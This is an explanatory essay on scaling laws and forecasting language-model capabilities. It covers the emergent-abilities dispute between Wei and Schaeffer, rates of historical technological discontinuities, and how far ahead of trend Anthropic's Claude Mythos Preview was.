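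Given these results, someone who appeals to a smooth trend on a task has to show that the task has one. The results don't mean that 61% of abilities arrive suddenly, because jumps were only one of five irregular patterns, and a different scoring rule can smooth out some jumps, as Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023. The models also came from only two projects.

Prediction has improved since. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to forecast a model's accuracy from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a conventional curve. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but an average can hide a large error on one task. The method also relies on earlier scores, which give little information when they are all close to zero.

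*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) examines that harder case. A common approach is to predict the loss on the task and then convert it into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. Loss often improves while accuracy is still at the level of guessing, so it can give early warning. But on the steep part of the curve, a small error in predicted loss becomes a large error in predicted accuracy.

Suppose accuracy climbs from 10% to 90% as the loss falls by 0.1, and the model's true accuracy will be 50%. A loss forecast that is off by 0.018 would put accuracy at 31% or 69%, depending on the direction of the error, and one that is off by 0.149 would put it at almost 0% or almost 100%. The Delphi forecasts had errors of these sizes, though Delphi measured loss on general text. A developer training the largest model yet may also have no earlier models on the steep part of the curve to estimate its shape from.

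The most surprising reports tend to concern tasks that forecasters have the least experience with. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that researchers had not tested earlier scaling methods on graduate-level science or olympiad programming. Companies also train their models further after the stage that scaling laws describe. This later training often brings out abilities the model already had, so models built with similar computing power can perform very differently, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes.

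### Whether a fitted trend is a law

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) rejects the comparison of scaling laws to physical laws, such as the limit on the speed of light, because physical laws have centuries of precise experiments behind them, while even the power-law form of scaling may be an artifact of fitting too rigid a formula.

Researchers also disagree about why the pattern exists. The mainstream view, according to *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), is that text has a power-law structure and models inherit it. The quantization model is one version of this view. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) supports a rival explanation, that the network's own mathematics produces a power law with an exponent of 1/3 whether or not the data have a power-law structure. The corrected Chinchilla exponents, 0.35 and 0.37, are fairly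 close to 1/3.

The disagreement matters when a developer changes the training text. If the exponent comes from the data, the new curve may have a different slope, and a forecast from the old curve will get worse the further ahead it extends. If *Neural Scaling Universality* is right that the exponents are fixed, the curve shifts but keeps its slope. In February 2026 Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues wrote in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* that no existing theory could predict the exponents for any modern language model. They offered the first theory that could, for cases where data are the limiting factor, and it matched experiments on two collections of text. Their theory is an advance for the mainstream side, but it doesn't yet cover the largest models.

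Without an agreed mechanism, nobody can say where the pattern should stop. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) specifies that it holds within a family of similar models, and *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) warns that changing the data or the training method can change the curve itself. Chinchilla made such a change by using the same computing power as Gopher but dividing it differently between model size and data. The corrected formula gives a loss of 2.000 for Gopher's size and data and 1.974 for Chinchilla's, which is only 1.3% lower. Yet Chinchilla scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A forecaster who assumed that developers would keep dividing computing power as Gopher's had would have underestimated the improvement.

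The formula also takes the budget as given. It predicts the loss of a model trained with a hundred times Chinchilla's computing power, but not whether anyone will pay to train one. A trend over calendar years, such as the rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, also depends on that spending.

The trend is still useful evidence. Astronomers used Kepler's laws to predict the planets' positions for decades before Newton explained the laws, and a pattern that has held over seven orders of magnitude is much better evidence than three points on a chart. Samuel Bowman wrote in 2023 that scaling laws precisely predict "some coarse-but-useful measures" of future models' capability (quoted in Willison, 2023), and the Delphi forecasts support his claim. He called this predictability unusual even in the history of modern AI research.

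That record supports predictions about what the trend measured. If scores on a particular task have themselves followed a clean line over a wide range of model sizes, with the same recipe and scoring, a reader has good reason to check a score that lands far from it. The same is true of the loss. Suppose a developer reported that a model trained like Chinchilla, but with a hundred times the computing power, had reached a loss of 1.60 on the same kind of text. The reader should suspect that the test text had leaked into the training data, because 1.60 is below the floor in both Hoffmann's fit and the corrected one. If the developer instead reported a loss of 1.89 and a sudden ability to add, the scaling law would give the reader no reason to doubt either claim.

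## The dispute over emergent abilities

Addition was one of the first abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether such jumps are real changes in the models or come from how people score the tests. Scoring explains many of the jumps. This gives readers less reason to doubt a reported jump, because it shows how steady progress can produce one.

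### The jumps that Wei and colleagues collected

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores stay near chance as models grow, up to some size, and then rise well above it. They call this rise unpredictable, meaning that nobody could have forecast it simply by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. They also point out that developers didn't deliberately train the models on these tasks, so nobody has a full list of abilities to watch for.

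"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" presents eight examples of emergent abilities from five families of models, including GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM. Each prompt contained one or more worked examples of the task. On short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while those with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

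A plausible theory about a model's limits can fail, as another example shows. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored at chance even with 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the cause might be its design, which reads text in only one direction, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both. PaLM kept the one-directional design, used about eight times as much computing power, and beat chance. Anyone who had doubted the PaLM result because of the developers' explanation would have been wrong.

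But the graphs have few points. Chinchilla's MMLU score rose from chance to well above it between a model with 7 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, which used 66 times as much computing power. If the score had risen steadily across that gap, the graph would look the same. The size at which an ability appears also depends on how developers train the model. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, although much larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models had not.

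Wei and colleagues also considered whether tests that give no credit for partly correct answers could be hiding gradual progress. On six tasks, they found that larger models among the small LaMDA models assigned more probability to the correct answers, even though their scores were all near chance. But they thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps, because some occurred on multiple-choice questions, and on three other tasks the jump remained when they used metrics that give partial credit.

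### What all-or-nothing scoring does to a steady improvement

A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the scoring explanation into a testable theory. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, and the answer counts only if all *L* tokens are right. If the errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is

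*p*ᴸ.

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives the following scores.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the score appears to jump suddenly. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit isn't true of real answers, but it still reproduces the shape of the published curves.

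Small tests make abilities seem to emerge more suddenly than they do. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right has about a 90% chance of getting none right on a test of 100 questions, so a researcher would probably record no ability. On 10,000 questions, the same model would get about ten right.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the theory's three predictions about arithmetic on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers.

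The researchers first predicted that the jump would disappear if they kept the same answers and changed only the metric. They counted how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct each answer, and by that measure the models improved steadily with size. They also predicted that a larger test would show some ability in the small models, and all four beat chance. Finally, they correctly predicted that as answers got longer, the all-or-nothing score would fall roughly geometrically, while the number of corrections would grow roughly in proportion to length.

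These results support the theory well, but four models are too few to show that progress was smooth throughout. The largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so a real jump could have occurred between those two sizes.

Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't run most of the other models, so they examined published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. If the jumps were in the models, they should appear under any reasonable metric. At most five of the 39 metrics they examined showed possible jumps. Two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the jumps that Wei had labelled by hand. One requires an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gives a point if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option.

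The 92% is weaker evidence than it looks, because those metrics would also dominate the list if researchers used them on most of the tasks. Rescoring the same models is a better test. LaMDA's jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth. On a question with two options, a model that raises the probability of the correct one from 49% to 51% goes from wrong to right, but its squared error falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

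Simulations also weakened the evidence that Wei and colleagues drew from partial-credit metrics. Two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. In the simulations, small changes in the error rate per token produced sharp changes in both scores.

In the last experiment, the three researchers deliberately created jumps in vision models, where, as far as they knew, nobody had seen abrupt new abilities. They trained image classifiers of increasing size on handwritten digits, and accuracy rose smoothly. When they gave credit only if a network classified five digits out of five correctly, an "emergent" ability appeared. They got similar results with handwritten characters from many alphabets, and with networks that compress and reconstruct photographs, where they counted a reconstruction as a success only if its error fell below a chosen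 cutoff.

### Why this reply is a good model for sceptics

Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a specific way the reported jumps could have arisen without any sudden change in the models, rather than rejecting them for breaking a trend. They derived predictions from this explanation that their experiments could have contradicted. For example, if the chance of getting each digit right had jumped between two models, counting the wrong digits would not have smoothed the curve.

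The critics also accepted the scores, which showed that the largest GPT-3 model could add and that the smaller ones failed nearly every time. They disputed the claim that the ability broke the trend.

It is therefore a mistake to cite their paper as a reason to doubt a surprising score. If steady progress can take a test from 0.1% to 60%, a leap in an all-or-nothing score is less improbable than it looks, which weakens the second step of the argument for discounting. The leap may even be predictable. Suppose the error rate per token falls from 50% to 20% when a model becomes ten times larger. A forecaster who expects the same proportional fall from the next tenfold increase would predict an error rate of 8%, and so a score of about 43% on ten-token answers. The earlier scores alone, 0.1% and 11%, would give her little basis for a forecast.

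Schaeffer put the conclusion more strongly in public than in the paper. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, quotes him as saying that the mirage exists only "because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper claims only that some of the reported abilities appear to be mirages, and explicitly allows that language models may have emergent abilities. The evidence supports the more cautious claim. It comes from two kinds of arithmetic problem, one survey of published results and a few LaMDA tasks.

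Chance may also have produced some of the jumps on the list. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, and Schaeffer and colleagues assume about 40 metrics per task and ten model families. Multiplying these gives 88,000 combinations, though they put the total at about a million. A researcher looking through that many curves would probably find some that jump by luck.

### A threshold that remains under smoother metrics

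Quanta Magazine reports that other scientists thought the work didn't fully dispel the idea of emergence. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) provides the best evidence for their view. In it, Du, Zeng and colleagues compared scores with the model's average loss instead of its size, since a small model with enough training can match a larger one.

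In "Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" (2024), Du and colleagues trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on between 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 sets of questions. Models of different sizes got about the same scores when they had the same loss.

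On eight of the 12 sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, all three models stayed at chance until their loss reached about 2.2, and then began to improve. Two of the four were broad exams, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval. The others were English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. (The figure of 2.2 applies only to Du's training text and way of dividing it into tokens, so it isn't comparable with the losses in the Chinchilla formula.)

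Du and colleagues then tried Schaeffer's remedy on the two exams, measuring the probability that the model gave to the correct option instead of counting correct answers. That probability also stayed flat until the loss fell to 2.2. Each question asks for a single choice among four options, so errors can't compound over a long string of tokens.

The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but Du and colleagues explain why that may mean little. A model that always gives each of the four options 25% has a Brier score of

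0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

On a question with four options, a model that gives each option 25% gets a Brier score of 0.75. A model that always gives the first option 100% scores 0 when that option is right, a quarter of the time, and 2 when it is wrong, for an average of 1.5. Lower is better, so the first model looks twice as good, although neither has learned anything about the questions. A Brier score that falls smoothly from 1.5 to 0.75 may therefore show only that a model has stopped being overconfident. In Du's runs, the score didn't drop below 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold.

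They suspect the same thing happened with Schaeffer's LaMDA results. By their calculation, only the largest LaMDA model did better than uniform guessing on the four tasks. They had to infer how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the scores, so this is less certain than their own results.

Learning how to answer multiple-choice questions does not seem to explain the change at that point, because RACE, a reading test with a similar format, was among the eight on which scores rose from the start. Du and colleagues think the difference is difficulty, because a RACE question comes with the passage that contains the answer, while MMLU requires knowledge of law, history or science.

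These results bear more on whether people can predict an ability than on whether it appears suddenly. Scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, but someone who had tested only earlier copies would have seen scores stay at 25% and couldn't have told from them when, or whether, they would rise. Scores that stay at chance are therefore poor evidence that the next model will fail too.

Another team needs to confirm the threshold. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, but none got far enough to test it, and the researchers lacked suitable data for two other well-known model families. They applied the smoother metrics to the exams but scored the word problems only by exact match, so all-or-nothing scoring could still explain the pattern there.

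*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the dispute as a contrast between exact-match scores, which jump, and token-level probabilities, which improve smoothly. This summary fits GPT-3's arithmetic but is too simple for MMLU, where the probability of the correct option also stayed flat.

### Sharp changes during training

Studying a single training run avoids one weakness of comparisons between models, because researchers can save copies as often as they like and see whether a score jumped or climbed quickly. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, used this approach to look for sudden changes in a network with 3.6 million parameters, about 50,000 times smaller than GPT-3. They trained it five times, from different random starting points, to predict Shakespeare one character at a time.

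At first the network produced mostly single letters and fragments such as "yo". Then whole words such as "you" became common, and the average length of its correct words rose from about 1.5 characters to 2.5. Several statistics of its word use changed together at around epochs 230 to 250 (an epoch is a pass through the training text), but the loss curve showed no sign of these changes.

Hong and Hong argue that scoring can't explain the change because they used continuous measures. But all those measures depend on an all-or-nothing score, which marks each word correct or incorrect by whether it occurs in the training text. If the network gets each letter right half the time, it will get about 13% of three-letter words right, and at 90% per letter it will get 73% right. Steady progress on letters could therefore produce much of what they saw. They could check this by plotting the probability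 that the network gives to each letter of "you" over the course of training.

Stronger evidence of abrupt change comes from induction heads, mechanisms inside the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict that whatever followed it will come next. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic compared a model's loss on tokens late in a passage with its loss near the beginning. The difference measures how much the earlier text improves the model's predictions. In models with more than one layer, most of this improvement appeared in a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the abruptness, because loss is a continuous measure.

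*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, uses induction heads as its case study of sudden transitions during training. Such a transition does not imply an equally sharp difference between finished models of different sizes. Models with hundreds of times more parameters than the smallest in Olsson's study went through the same change early in training, so the finished models all had the ability.

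A model can also learn gradually before its scores suddenly rise, as the work on quiet features showed. An evaluator who could detect useful structure forming inside the model might get some warning of the ability, even while every score was still at chance.

### Learning from the prompt, and the word "emergence"

Another explanation is that models learn from examples in the prompt. When researchers tested GPT-3 on sums, they first showed it some solved ones. Learning from such examples without further training is called in-context learning. Lu and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), concluded that the supposed emergent abilities "result from a combination of in-context learning, model memory, and linguistic knowledge".

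If they are right, a larger model may succeed at dozens of new tasks because it has become better at one thing, using the examples in its prompt. Krakauer and colleagues describe this improvement as predictable. They also mention a second cause from the same line of work, the extra training that teaches models to follow instructions. Researchers can test the explanation by removing the examples and using models without the extra training. Abilities that came from either source should then shrink or disappear.

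This explanation wouldn't make the original scores wrong. A user can still get the model to add by putting three solved sums in the prompt. The explanation matters more for claims about what a model would do without such examples.

Krakauer and colleagues object to the word "emergence" itself. In the study of complex systems, a property is emergent if it allows a new and simpler description that leaves out most of the details. For example, engineers can use water's pressure and mass to predict its flow without following each molecule. An abrupt change is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in this sense.

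Some researchers would reserve the word "emergent" for models that both succeed at a task and form compressed representations of it internally. Suppose one network has memorised all 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers, while another has learned to add column by column and carry. Both score 100%, but only the second would have an emergent ability in this sense. A researcher couldn't use Wei's jumps or Schaeffer's smooth curves to tell the two apart, and would have to look inside the networks or test them on longer numbers.

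A company that calls an ability "emergent" in a press release might mean that it appeared suddenly, that nobody expected it, or that nobody trained the model for it. Each claim needs different evidence, so a reader needs to know which one the company means before deciding whether to believe it.

### Which metric a capability claim should use

An accountant who asks a model to add up invoices needs the right total. She would find a model that gets most of the digits right useless and a later one that gets them all right useful, even if the chance of getting each digit right improved smoothly between them. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and say they know of no studies of whether people's own judgements have a threshold like this.

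The effect is much larger for long tasks. In a program of 1,000 tokens in which every token matters, a model that gets 99% of tokens right would produce a working program about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9% it would succeed 37% of the time, and at 99.99% about 90%. These figures are too pessimistic, because programmers and AI agents can test their work and fix mistakes, but a small change in reliability can still determine whether a system is usable.

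The smoother metric isn't a neutral measure of the ability either. If a sum comes to 7,325, counting wrong digits scores the answers 7,324 and 1,325 equally, though the first is off by 1 and the second by 6,000. A continuous metric can also improve when a model has learned nothing about the questions, as Du's example of the overconfident model shows.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly under a right-or-wrong metric but gradually under a finer one. The answer depends on what the capability claim is for. If a company says its model can do a job, it should report how often the model completes the whole job. A researcher forecasting the next model's performance should also track a continuous measure, as Schaeffer and colleagues recommend, or use a test large enough to detect very low success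 rates. Anyone who says an ability appeared suddenly should show the curve under both kinds of metric.

A reader can sometimes check whether the scoring explains a jump. The best scores on the invented company's test were 5%, 10% and 15% before the new model got 70%. If each answer takes ten steps and one mistake makes the answer wrong, these scores correspond to error rates of about 26%, 21%, 17% and 3.5% per step. The error rate fell by a fifth, then by a sixth, and then by four fifths. All-or-nothing scoring therefore can't account for this jump, and assuming more or fewer steps doesn't change that. The remaining explanations are a real acceleration or some other fault in the test.

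### What would settle the dispute

The two sides agree on more than the word "mirage" suggests. Wei and colleagues had already accepted that right-or-wrong scoring can hide progress, and Schaeffer and colleagues write that some abilities might genuinely appear abruptly. Both accept that scores on some tasks jump. The open questions are how many of those jumps would remain with better measurement and whether anyone can forecast them.

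Neither team has said what evidence would change its mind, but their arguments imply an answer. Schaeffer's explanation would fail for any task on which the probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong ones, measured over thousands of questions, stayed flat through a series of closely spaced models and then jumped from one model to the next. Scores on Du's exams stayed flat up to a threshold but then rose gradually, so they don't meet this condition.

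A successful forecast would be the strongest evidence against the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable. Researchers would have to use only models that score at chance on a new task, publish the loss at which they expect scores to start rising, and then train a larger model to test the forecast. They would need to do this for several tasks, because one correct forecast could be luck.

Such experiments are expensive. Du's three main training runs alone took about 51,000 GPU-days, or 50 days on 1,024 of the specialised processors used for AI. A company that already trains models of many sizes could run such an experiment more cheaply by publishing its forecasts before it tests the largest model.

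## How often trends break, and the case of Claude Mythos Preview

When a company reports a leap in its AI's ability, a reader can ask how often such leaps have happened in other technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) looked for them in 38 trends across about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs. The researchers measured each jump in years of earlier progress, as in the example of the invented company, and judged by eye whether it was robust.

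Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump worth at least ten years of progress. Twelve, or 32%, had one that was both robust and worth at least a hundred years, and ten events account for all of these jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events and suggests reasons for several.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
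| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | about 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 350 | Aircraft at last had the range |
| The Paris Gun, First World War | Height reached by a man-made object | about 230 | Earlier armies had no use for such a gun |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy for a given weight of explosive | about 7,000 | New physics and a huge budget |
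| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature of a superconductor | 140 | A new class of material |

The 1919 flight is probably the most useful of these for thinking about AI. Aircraft had been getting faster for 16 years, but none could cross the Atlantic, so none of that progress showed in the record for crossing it. By the time they had the range, they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Someone who followed only Atlantic crossings would not have expected such a speed for centuries, but they could have seen the jump coming if they had also followed the speed and range of aircraft.

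The size of a jump also depends on the curve an analyst fits to the earlier points. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if ships were growing along a straight line or an exponential curve. But naval ships had been growing faster than exponentially, and Grace finds that the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early on a curve that allows for this.

AI Impacts chose trends that someone already suspected contained a jump, so the 32% is too high for an arbitrary trend, and the researchers call their result a "loose upper bound". Two of the 38 trends concern AI. The ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 contain no jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The error rate in image recognition didn't jump that far either when the neural network AlexNet won the main contest in 2012, but the researchers had only two earlier years to compare it with.

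### Which rate to use as a prior

The 32% is the share of trends that jumped at some point in their recorded history, which for some trends covers centuries. A reader judging a single new report needs the rate of jumps instead. For large, robust jumps, AI Impacts gives two candidate rates, 0.1% per trend per year and 1.4% per new data point.

These sound compatible until someone applies them to AI. Suppose a benchmark gets 30 new record scores a year. The first rate gives a 0.1% chance of a large jump in that year. The second gives

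1 − 0.986³⁰ ≈ 34%.

Records for tall buildings or long bridges could be decades apart, so a rate per record means something different for them. The choice of reference class, the group of past cases used to calculate a rate, changes the answer here by a factor of more than 300.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem by starting from a list that wasn't compiled with discontinuities in mind. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia history of technology and judged, mostly from their Wikipedia entries, that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He considered 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. He guessed that a third of those 12 would meet AI Impacts' standard, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%. The method is quick and subjective, and Sempere warned that a person interested in discontinuities may see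 too many of them.

He rounded the 8% to 10% and estimated that a technology that has such a jump at all has about a 1% chance of it each year, which gives 0.1% a year overall. For AI he raised the 10% to 30% and the 1% to 2%, which gives 0.6% a year, and admitted that he had no principled way of making this adjustment.

A member of the AI Impacts team replied that a category as broad as robotics contains many technologies, so a jump somewhere in it is more likely than a jump in any one of them. The estimate for AI therefore depends on whether AI is one technology or a category. Another critic thought the exercise was misguided, because almost anything looks continuous to someone with enough hindsight and archives. This critic preferred to ask whether a change was sudden for the people it affected. European ships improved gradually, for example, but the change was sudden for the Aztecs.

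The choice matters most when nobody has checked the report. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an error that would produce the same report. The ceiling formula divides the prior probability of the claim by that of the error to give the odds that the claim is true. A prior of 0.1% then leaves the claim about 2% probable, a prior of 0.6% makes it 11%, and one of 1.4% makes it 22%. If an audit cuts the chance of an undetected error to 0.1%, the three figures become 50%, 86% and 93%.

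These rates are all for jumps of a century or more. The invented company's jump was worth ten years of progress, and AI Impacts found about six times as many jumps of at least that size, counting doubtful ones. That would put the rate near 9% per new data point, so the 5% prior in the first worked example was not unreasonable.

People also hear about a benchmark because its scores jumped. If researchers follow 200 benchmarks and each has a 0.1% chance of a large jump this year, the chance that at least one will jump is 18%. The 0.1% figure applies to a reader who chose her benchmark in advance. If she is reacting to whichever benchmark is in the news, 18% is closer to the right figure, although more benchmarks also mean more chances for a jump to be reported in error.

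### Two forecasts of a gold medal

In late 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how far to trust smooth trends. Christiano expected fairly steady improvement at anything people care about, because somebody has usually built a system that does a job slightly worse before anyone builds one that does it very well. Yudkowsky thought that such curves look smooth mainly in hindsight and can't be used to predict when a particular ability will arrive.

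They looked for a question on which these views implied different odds, and found one in whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by the end of 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold.

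Yudkowsky had given the outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano had. A reader who had trusted them equally should have moved to odds of about 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour. If no AI had succeeded, she should have moved towards Christiano, but only to about 52%. Both men had thought a gold medal unlikely, so the result counts only slightly more against Christiano than against Yudkowsky. Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem, which neither model did.

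The result is better evidence about the pace of progress than about its smoothness. Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 in 2024, one point short of gold, so the 2025 score of 35 was a modest increase. Someone who believes in steady trends could say that Christiano was right to expect one and only underestimated how steep it would be. But in 2024 people had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. The 2025 models read the problems in ordinary English and kept to the contestants' time limit, so under equal conditions the rise would probably have been steeper.

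Other forecasters did no better. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the experts' average probability for a gold medal by 2025 was 8.6%. The average for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, was 2.3%. In 2026 the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its current panel is substantially underestimating progress.

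A reader can correct for forecasters' underestimates. Suppose scores that forecasters give a 5% chance happen 20% of the time. If a report of such a score has a 5% chance of error, the correction raises her probability that the report is true from 50% to 80%. The correction applies to benchmark scores, because the record of underestimates comes from them. It gives her no reason to raise her forecast of AI's effect on employment, for example. Forecasters who have noticed their mistake may also have adjusted already.

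### Where Mythos Preview fell on the index

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners, mainly because of the model's skill at hacking. The company claimed a jump in ability and published measurements of it. The models it has released since then show how ability changed after that.

The measurements of general ability use Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The method assumes that a model of capability *C* will get a score of about

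1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty *D*, where *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A program finds the values that best fit all the known scores, so analysts can compare models that took different tests.

The formula also shows why easy tests are a problem. When *a*(*C* − *D*) goes from 0 to 1, the expected score rises from 50% to 73%. When it goes from 4 to 5, the score rises only from 98% to 99%, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide. Anthropic writes in Mythos Preview's system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, that most of its benchmarks were below the model's level, which makes the estimate less certain. Most of those benchmarks are also internal, so outsiders can't recompute the score.

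Nine days after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. In the system card for that model it fitted a straight line to its eight leading models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it:

5.8 / 13.6 ≈ 0.43 years,

or about five months of progress at the earlier rate.

By AI Impacts' standard this is tiny, since a ten-year discontinuity would have required 136 points. The rates in that study therefore don't show how surprising Mythos Preview was. A better comparison is with how closely earlier models followed the line, which Anthropic describes as steady. Anthropic later gave a 95% interval for Mythos Preview, from about 3 points below its estimate to 4 points above. The low end is still about 3 points above the line, or nearly three months ahead, ignoring any uncertainty about the line itself.

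### The same jump with different slope ratios

Anthropic's first system card expressed the jump as a slope ratio instead. An analyst picks a date as the breakpoint, fits one line to the models before it and another to those after it, and divides the second slope by the first. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, progress went from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, it went from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28.

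A single jump would produce such a range. If progress had run at 13.6 points a year throughout, except for an extra 5.8 points on the day Mythos Preview came out, an analyst measuring the slope over the last two months would find 48 points a year, or 3.6 times the old rate. Over the last five months the slope would be 27.5 (2.0 times), and over the last year 19.4 (1.4 times). A headline that progress has quadrupled could therefore be arithmetically correct and still badly mislead anyone trying to predict the next model. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the steeper trend would continue.

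Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI's own work on AI, which the company interprets as a doubling of the pace of progress. It therefore had a stake in whether the jump reflected such a doubling, and it concluded that the jump did not. The most direct of its four reasons was that the staff involved, when interviewed, attributed the gains to human research. Anthropic concedes that this is the reason it can least support in public, because the research is sensitive, although it gave outside reviewers more detail. The policy also covers whether a model could replace the company's researchers. Anthropic judged from daily use that Mythos Preview was not close to doing so, and this counted most in its decision that the model had not crossed the threshold.

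Anthropic was also somewhat sceptical of its own employees' claims. In the first weeks of internal use, several people said that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. When Anthropic followed up, it found real contributions that were smaller than first reported. In some apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out a method that a person had specified. Anthropic admits that it followed up mainly on the positive claims, so it might have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

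### One model by six measures

*How good is Mythos?*, a blog post from May 2026, estimates how far ahead of trend the model was on public measures that include other companies' models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) does the same for hacking, using about fifteen benchmarks. Their estimates and Anthropic's own figure vary widely.

| Measure | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|
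| Anthropic's index, Anthropic's models only | about 5 |
| Estimated public ECI, all companies | 1 (range −1 to 3.7) |
| The same, with some benchmarks replaced or added | 2 (range 0.3 to 4.5) |
| Public hacking tests available in May, pooled | 0.75 |
| Epoch's hacking index, June | 7 (90% interval 3 to 13) |
| SWE-bench Verified alone | 10 |

The last row is the least informative. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, had hardly risen for almost a year, so even a modest gain equals many months of progress at the earlier rate. Mythos Preview also scored 93.9%, so it must have passed more than half of the 82 problems that OpenAI's audit had found faulty. Anthropic denies that memorisation mainly explains its gains on such tests, but a reader has good reason to set this score aside.

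The difference between five months and one comes largely from which companies are compared. According to *Claude Mythos #3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the technologist Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale and found no acceleration across the industry. Earlier Claude models had been well behind OpenAI's on the index, and Mythos Preview was narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the conversion was meaningful. Mowshowitz thinks it was, but would still compare Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models, because whatever lowered their scores on this index should have lowered its score too.

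Naam and Mowshowitz can both be right, because they are discussing different claims. The jump is good evidence that Anthropic sped up but poor evidence that AI progress as a whole did, since a company that catches up with its rivals barely raises the overall record.

*How good is Mythos?* dates every other model from its general release but dates Mythos Preview from its announcement, when the public couldn't yet use it. At 13.6 points a year, each month of delay accounts for 1.1 points, so dating the model two months later would remove about two of Anthropic's five months.

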